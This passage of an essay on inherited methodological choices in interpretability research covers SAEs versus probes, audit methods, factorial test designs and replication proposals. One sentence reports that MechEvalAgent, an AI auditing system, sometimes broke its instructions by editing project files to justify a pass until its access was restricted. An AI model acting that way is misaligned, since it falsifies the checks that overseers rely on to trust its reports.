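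*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier forum essay, raised general doubts about whether interpretability tools were useful. For example, it noted that its author had never seen anyone in industry use one popular technique for highlighting pixels. A reader could have accepted all of this without knowing whether an SAE would beat a linear probe.

Potts defends the field on different grounds, saying that interpretability researchers worry about their methods, beliefs and minor setbacks more than researchers in any other area of AI. He contrasts them with researchers in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. When reports attributed supposed post-training breakthroughs to contaminated test data, he says, those researchers carried on and made progress without declaring a crisis.

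One contrasting example cannot establish a difference between whole fields. Researchers can also worry about a method and still use it, as Nanda's 2024 reply to Bushnaq illustrates. A leading SAE group designed a test its own method could fail, published the failure and changed its plans, which is more useful evidence for the defence.

Potts does not defend the way the field took up SAEs. He says people equated interpretability with SAEs for about ten months, from May 2024 to March 2025, so "for years" describes reverse-engineering in general much better than SAEs. He also says that most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential SAE researchers expressed doubts, after which opinion swung abruptly and too far. If he is right, the correction was quick largely because these influential researchers happened to test their own method. In Zollman's terms, the field resembled a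 network in which everyone watches the same few members, so corrections and mistakes spread equally fast.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) gives examples of interpretability improving models, such as a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers that its inventors used to build a better classifier. But he concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find or fix it.

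Others think changing course was the mistake. One commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the benefits of their theories, and that demanding results within ten years steers researchers away from such breakthroughs. Google DeepMind's team replies that some researchers should pursue curiosity-driven work, but that too many already prefer it. The team admits that it is hard to tell how many people are attempting complete reverse-engineering. Without that number, neither side can show that the field puts too much or too little effort into it.

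### Judging the case by degrees

These accounts come from only two companies, and the same team wrote two of the three announcements. Google DeepMind's team denies that it needed to prove itself useful to Google, but outsiders cannot check how much such pressures mattered. Hindsight also makes the team's choices harder to judge, because the same year of work on reconstruction would now look like sensible preparation if SAEs had beaten the probes. No one knows what the team would have discovered in 2024 if it had spent the year on probes.

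Whether choosing SAEs was an error depends on what researchers wanted them to do. Linear probes were already the better choice for detecting a known concept, but nobody had compared the two methods well before early 2025, so choosing SAEs before then looks like a second-degree error. After that, a researcher who knew the results and still chose SAEs for this purpose without a special reason was making a third-degree error. A critic could reply that Liebowitz and Margolis also count an error as third-degree if people had a feasible way to recognise it, and that a comparison with probes was feasible by 2024. On that reading, which the team's admission of tactical errors supports, the third-degree error lasted up to a year.

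No alternative has clearly beaten SAEs at discovering unknown concepts, so on present evidence it is not an error to keep using them for that purpose. Critics of complete reverse-engineering have not named a method that would achieve it, but argue that researchers should pursue a different goal. The three degrees of path dependence don't apply to that dispute, because they compare only ways of reaching a given goal.

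Researchers adopted SAEs in response to early evidence for superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread that evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an image model with neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata had believed superposition was the explanation, but now blames flaws in the model's architecture and weak tools. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

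If this is correct, researchers could often have studied neurons directly instead of training SAEs to untangle them. The error would mostly be second-degree, because researchers generalised from the model they had before anyone knew it was unusual. But better architectures were available for years before Cammarata's essay, so someone could have repeated the early analysis sooner.

Cammarata calls the idea a working hypothesis. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises supporting evidence from a second Goodfire post, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. The commentator also points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the techniques work on models whose architecture is secret.

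## How to audit inherited assumptions

Google DeepMind's researchers tested a method they were already using. To check a whole field's inherited choices, someone has to go through many papers, record which choices each one relies on, and find out whether anyone has tested them. Several audits from 2026 do part of this.

### What authors disclose

An experiment supports a causal claim, such as "these attention heads pick out the indirect object", only under certain assumptions. Econometricians call these identification assumptions and expect authors to state them. In activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a route that the network normally leaves unused. In Makelov and colleagues' tiny network, the patch did activate such a route.

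Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for such statements in ten papers, hand-picked to cover four kinds of method. One coder scored each paper on four dimensions. Two coders then applied the same rubric to a sample of 30 papers. The last column of the table gives their Cohen's κ, which is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

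| Dimension | Result for the ten papers | Agreement on the 30 papers | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim in the abstract | 2 causal without a stated basis, 8 implicitly causal | 80% | 0.56 |
| Identification assumptions | 0 with a dedicated section, 6 with partial discussion, 4 with none | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test that could prove an assumption false | 0 with a full test, 3 with a sensitivity analysis, 7 with none | 77% | 0.52 |
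| Validation score offered in place of an assumption | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

The last row covers papers that treat a score, such as how much of a model's performance a circuit preserves, as support for a causal claim without stating what else the claim requires. The two papers that avoided this both focused mainly on how interpretability methods fail.

Both coders also reported that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. They could hardly have found one, because such a section would be in the body of a paper and they saw only each paper's title, abstract, type of method, venue and year. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they coded abstracts, yet still call the absence of these sections their robust finding. Someone searched the main text of only ten of the papers, so the finding is robust only for those ten.

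Another problem is that the coders agreed on assumptions for only 57% of papers, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. They mostly disagreed about whether an ordinary remark on limitations counts as partly stating an assumption. Under a strict rule for settling disagreements, 19 papers offered a validation score instead of an assumption, compared with 26 under a permissive rule.

A missing section does not show that a paper is wrong. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), an audit of papers that use a language model to judge other systems, also distinguishes failing to disclose something from reaching a false conclusion. Publication dates also matter. Lin and Liu criticize Wang and colleagues' paper on the indirect-object circuit for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about unused routes, but Makelov and colleagues published it about a year after that paper.

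### What zero cases can show

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot audit of ten alignment papers, two of them on interpretability. Navaie coded all ten alone. Nine discussed limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and one met the standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim.

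The method partly explains that zero. Other groups usually replicate a result after its publication, so the original paper can seldom cite their replications. To find out whether anyone has tested a claim, an auditor also has to search later papers.

Even without that problem, ten papers are few. Navaie gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0 to 27.8% for the true rate of independent verification. The interval contains every rate p that is compatible with the sample, meaning that the observed rate lies within z = 1.96 standard errors of p. For a sample of n papers, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). When the observed rate is zero, the upper limit is therefore the value of p that satisfies

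p = z·√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p = z²(1 − p)/n, which rearranges to p = z²/(n + z²). Since z² is 3.8415, the limit for ten papers is 3.8415/13.8415, or 27.8%. For 30 papers it is 3.8415/33.8415, or 11.4%. As a check, if 27.8% of all papers had independent verification, a random sample of ten would contain no verified papers about 4% of the time.

Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research. That would be reasonable if the sample were random and the coder reliable, though "not common" could still mean one paper in four. The formula accounts only for chance in random sampling, so it does not apply to Lin and Liu's ten hand-picked papers. For their 30 papers, the 11.4% limit would apply only to what can be learned from abstracts. Navaie has registered a larger study with a random sample of at least 30 papers and two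 coders, which should give a firmer estimate.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the results table lists scores of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. Full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty scored zero throughout.

Audits are more reliable when coders answer questions about plain facts. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a human and an automated coder agreed closely on whether authors had repeated an evaluation (κ = 0.89). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI models, reached agreement of 0.681 on which model a paper mainly evaluated, below the 0.80 target it had set in advance. *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026) used two AI models to code engineering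 papers. Their agreement was 0.35 on whether a comparison matched the quality of the results and 0.28 on whether the older method used as a baseline was efficient.

Inherited choices are well suited to auditing because many of the questions are factual. Two coders should rarely disagree about which metric a program calculates, but they may well disagree about whether the authors justified using it, so an auditor should record the two answers separately.

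### Listing and tracing the choices

An audit of inherited choices has seven steps: list the choices, trace each one to its first use, label every reuse, rank the choices, re-test those at the top, grade the results, and publish them. The list has to come from code as well as text, because authors may not mention a setting they never thought about.

*The Story Is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's report on how a model predicts acronyms, which evaluated a circuit by a correlation between logits. The code calculated this correlation from only the first 20 examples, which the report did not mention. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72 instead of 0.66. In another project, human reviewers criticised an unexplained switch to GPT-2 Medium. The code showed that the program had switched automatically when another model failed to load, so nobody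 had deliberately chosen GPT-2 Medium.

Bai and colleagues used MechEvalAgent, an AI system that checks interpretability projects by running their code, to find these problems. They tested it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. It found 67 of the 87 faults that human reviewers had found, and 51 others. The full system agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time. Versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with them about 45% of the time on average. A human check took 2.2 hours on average, while the system usually needed less than half an hour for an AI-generated project and about an hour for a human-written one.

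Given those figures, it is practical to list choices across hundreds of papers, but the system needs supervision. In early runs it sometimes broke its instructions by editing a project's files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access. The three human reviewers were all authors on the paper, and each project had only one reviewer. Some of the 51 extra faults may therefore reflect different readings of the checklist, as happened with a question about redundant code.

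Many papers have no code to check. In the engineering audit, only 14 of 57 articles linked to any. When code is missing, an auditor can ask the authors about a setting or record it as unknown.

To trace a design choice, an auditor follows citations and shared code back to the earliest use they can find. Lineage graphs can help the auditor choose which papers to read, and a software library's version history can show when a default value first appeared. The auditor should record where the search stopped, since an older source may exist.

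Each reuse then gets one of four labels:

- **Tested:** the authors, or a source they cite, compared the option with a named alternative on a similar model and task.
- **Argued for:** the authors give a reason but no comparison.
- **Copied:** the authors say where the option came from but not why they kept it.
- **Unstated:** the option appears only in the code.

Park and Jo say they took over settings "without retuning", so an auditor would label those settings "copied". If a paper used the pyvene tutorial but never mentioned the tutorial's noise level, the auditor would label that setting "unstated". Each reuse needs its own label, since a test on one model may not cover another.

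### Deciding what to test first

A long list will contain far more choices than anyone can re-test. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, an online post by the founder of a planned replication team, proposes five criteria for choosing papers: how much a paper influences discussion and policy, how much other research depends on it, how likely it is to fail, how difficult a replication would be, and how recent it is. For a single design choice, three quantities capture most of this:

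priority = (number of descendants × probability that the alternative changes a conclusion) / cost of the re-test

Suppose that 60 papers use a certain metric, the auditor gives a 20% chance that another metric would change a typical conclusion, and the re-test takes 10 GPU-hours. The re-test's priority is 60 × 0.2 / 10 = 1.2. If 200 papers share an assumption, the chance of changing their conclusions is 30%, and the re-test takes 1,000 GPU-hours, the priority is only 0.06. These numbers are invented, and in practice the probability is a guess. The paper count should include papers that only use the method as a tool.

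The formula favours small tests that take little time and compute. A field that followed it strictly might check every default value and never get to an assumption that hundreds of papers share but that takes far more work to test. An auditor can avoid this by reserving part of the available time and compute for the most widely inherited choices, however much work they take to test.

### A worked example with six choices

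The following study is invented. Its authors traced facts through a language model and found that restoring the middle layers has twice the effect of restoring other layers, a ratio of 2.0. An auditor finds six inherited choices and picks one alternative to each:

| Choice | Inherited option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A. Metric | Probability | Logit difference |
| B. Corruption | Noise | Word swap |
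| C. Layers restored together | Ten | One |
| D. Prompts | Original wording | Paraphrases |
| E. Combining prompts | Mean | Median |
| F. Facts included | Only those the model gets right | All |

Before running anything, the auditor decides what result would change the conclusion, such as a ratio below 1.2. FORRT, an organisation that promotes training in reproducible research, advises researchers to register both the analysis plan and the criteria for success before a replication. It warns that registration without an analysis plan does not stop researchers from trying several analyses and reporting the one they like.

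The auditor can then choose between three designs. Each combination of options runs with three random seeds, which draw different samples of prompts.

| Design | Combinations | Runs | Runs on each side of a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 7 | 21 | 3 |
| Fractional design | 16 | 48 | 24 |
| Every combination | 64 | 192 | 96 |

Changing one choice at a time requires the original settings and six variants. It is the quickest design, but it misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. Suppose that either noise or probability is enough to produce the peak. The ratios are then:

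| | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Word swap | 2.0 | 1.0 |

An auditor who changes only the metric or only the corruption in the original settings still gets 2.0, so both choices look harmless. But the peak disappears when the auditor changes both.

The full grid reveals this effect because it includes every combination of the six choices. But the number of combinations doubles with each added choice, so ten choices would produce 1,024.

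The fractional design is a compromise that covers six choices in 16 runs instead of the full 64. The auditor codes each inherited option as −1 and its alternative as +1, runs all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and sets the other two choices as E = A × B × C and F = B × C × D. For example, if only A is +1 among the first four, E is +1 and F is −1, so that run uses the logit difference and the median but keeps the inherited option for the other four choices.

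Each option then appears in eight of the 16 combinations, and every pair of choices is balanced. The average ratio is 2.0 with probability and 1.5 with the logit difference, so the metric has an effect of −0.5. The corruption has the same effect, and the other four choices have none. A joint effect of two choices can't distort these figures, though a joint effect of three could.

However, the fractional design cannot always identify which two choices act together. Because E equals A × B × C, the product C × E is the same as A × B in every run. A joint effect of metric and corruption therefore looks the same as a joint effect of the number of layers and the way of combining prompts. The metric and corruption are the more likely pair, since each also has an effect by itself. The auditor can confirm this by replacing the metric alone, the corruption alone, and both together, while keeping every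 other choice as inherited. This adds nine runs, for a total of 57, less than a third of the full grid.

More runs on each side also make a comparison more precise. If the ratio varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of a comparison is about 0.24 when changing one choice at a time, 0.09 in the fractional design and 0.04 in the full grid.

None of the designs can detect a problem with something held fixed throughout, such as the test model, or with an option the auditor left out. For example, a third metric might give a different result from the two tested.

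### A full grid on a real circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran a much larger grid on GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task, varying seven choices: the search objective, the type of ablation, the corruption, the metric, the rule for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time. Of the remaining 15,840 combinations, 8,279 produced no circuit.

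A fixed program turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement, of the kind a company might give a regulator, about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether few or many components took part. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to a few components in late layers.

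Standardising any one choice did not solve the problem. The metric mattered most, but fixing it only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, made almost no difference.

Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the circuits had ten connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.5%, while random circuits of those sizes disagreed 42.3% of the time. The search methods therefore found something real, but two analysts who each relied on one circuit would still often reach different accounts. Mahale tested only one model and one task, and about half of the surviving circuits came from one of the four metrics.

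A grid like this also counts every published option equally, including options that later research has criticised. The 73.2% therefore measures disagreement across published practice, and researchers who followed the best current advice might disagree less. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that large numbers of poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that people could use AI to generate many analyses and report the one they prefer.

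It can also be hard to tell which choices are responsible for a result. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) explains that researchers often use a regression to predict the result from the choices, and that this can mislead if the regression fits poorly. In the invented example, a regression that only added up separate effects would predict a ratio of 1.25 when both the metric and the corruption are replaced, but the true ratio is 1.0.

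Mahale proposes a rule that could make such grids routine. Anyone who files a claim about a circuit would declare the defensible settings and report what share support the claim. Regulators would accept the claim only if the share reached a threshold, such as 80% or 95%. They would not have to decide which settings are right, but they would have to check the list, because a company could reach the threshold by leaving out settings that don't support its claim.

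### Grading and publishing the result

Once the auditor knows which option is better, when that became known, and what switching would require, they can classify the path dependence using Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees. If the peak in the hypothetical study had remained after every change, any path dependence would be first-degree.

The peak disappears when the auditor uses word swaps and logit differences, so the grade depends on when the paper was published and whether suitable word pairs were available. A 2022 paper would contain a second-degree error, because nobody had compared the options yet. A 2026 paper that used noise and probability would contain a third-degree error if suitable word pairs were easy to build. If its facts had no suitable pairs, keeping noise could be sensible, though the authors could still have changed the metric with almost no extra work. When nobody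 knows which option is better, the result should get no grade.

Switching also makes results harder to compare with earlier papers, but authors who change a metric can mostly avoid this by reporting both the old and new metrics for a while.

The published audit should include the full list of choices, the labels, the code and the re-tests that found nothing. It should also acknowledge that its own results could be wrong. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* points out that a failed replication may be the replicator's mistake, and recommends contacting the original authors, trying to isolate the cause and, if the cause can't be found, reporting what was tried without claiming to know why the replication failed.

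### Making audits routine

Auditors would have much less to reconstruct if authors disclosed their assumptions. Lin and Liu propose that a paper state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports the claim, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. They also propose that it give a test or a possible counterexample for each core assumption and explain how the conclusions would change if one were false. They provide templates for four types of method.

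Of the 227 papers in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that reported a comparison judged by a language model, only 64.3% stated both the judge and the number of test items. Without these details, which authors could supply in one sentence, nobody can calculate how large a difference has to be to mean anything.

But authors can disclose only the choices they notice. Templates could also become inherited choices if authors paste in the same list of assumptions each time. Lin and Liu anticipate such boilerplate and want reviewers to look for real tests. It would also help to ask authors which settings they took from earlier work and who tested them.

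Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose an online platform for results that seldom become papers, such as failed replications, small corrections and unfinished experiments. One of their examples is a forum comment by a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit more strictly and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. Someone who read only the original paper would not learn of this. Users would also debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulated, much as Wikipedia's editors revise articles.

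Their proposal for source-based tracking suits inherited choices better. Researchers would link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions that support it. If an assumption proved false, the system would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert people who follow them. The scientists who kept using misidentified cell lines might have benefited from such a warning. Ordinary citation graphs can't provide it because they link only whole papers.

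But someone would have to enter all those links. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace them and people could check the results. They acknowledge that the platform depends on active users, whom they have not yet recruited. Some of its features could also strengthen lock-in. If votes or established experts' opinions determine which criticisms people see, few people may see a challenge to a popular convention. The proposal includes unfiltered views, which would reduce this risk for readers who use them.

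Replication teams pay people to do work that earns researchers little credit. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes a team that plans to rebuild each experiment from the original paper's description, then check the baselines, the statistics, and whether the effect appears in other models. Its founder expects most papers to hold up with at most two minor problems. He rejects bounties for volunteers because even a small replication can cost thousands of dollars in computing.

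A reader asked for an important safety paper from the last five years whose early replication would have saved other researchers significant effort. The founder named Redwood Research's adversarial training study, whose authors later admitted that parts of their first write-up were misleading. The founder did not show how much effort a replication would have saved. Another reader suggested that AI companies already replicate the methods they adopt. The founder doubted it, and replied that outsiders would not benefit from private results.

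Of these approaches, only replication teams and grids of settings produce new tests. Grids are better at showing how choices combine, while a team can notice problems that nobody thought to include in a grid. Disclosure and source tracking take less computing and make it easier to choose what to test with either method.

### Misleading audits

A paper that passes an audit may look more trustworthy than it is. Lan and colleagues warn of a "false sense of rigor" and want guidelines to be only one part of judging a study. Navaie adds that people tend to satisfy the letter of a checklist once rewards depend on it, and proposes seven safeguards. They include random checks of accepted papers, digital fingerprints that reveal whether files have changed, a public list of reported errors, and a lottery to decide which major claims an outside group must verify, so that laboratories can't steer auditors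 towards their best work. Nobody has tested the safeguards together, and Navaie concedes that a group with enough resources could still produce convincing but hollow evidence.

Auditors can mislead in the opposite direction by testing only choices that already look doubtful. The replication team uses likelihood of failure as one of its criteria, and its founder warns that a team with a mandate to find bad papers will find some. Suppose an auditor re-tests the ten most doubtful of 100 inherited choices and finds that six change a conclusion. The 60% rate does not apply to the other 90, which are probably sounder. The auditor can learn about those by also re-testing ten of them at random. Even if all ten are harmless, the Wilson limit of 27.8% means that about 25 of the 90 could still matter.

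A re-test can also repeat the error it was meant to find. Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit of a study that claims to locate the parts of a medical model that recognise signs of a heart attack. The auditors check the prompts, the corruption and the baselines, then reproduce the main plots with new seeds and equivalent prompts. The results match until the auditors replace probability with logit difference and find that several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect. If they had kept the original metric, they would have confirmed a false claim.

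Auditors should therefore change the metric in at least some runs, even when nobody has questioned it. If the two metrics disagree, that doesn't show which one is right, since the new metric may have its own faults. To find out, researchers need networks whose mechanisms they already know. Lan and colleagues recommend testing methods on such networks first, and point to InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly artificial models with known circuits. A metric that fails to identify those circuits is suspect, but one that succeeds may still fail on ordinary models, because a mechanism built in by researchers can be easier to find than one a network learns by itself, as the model organism experiments showed for planted behaviours.
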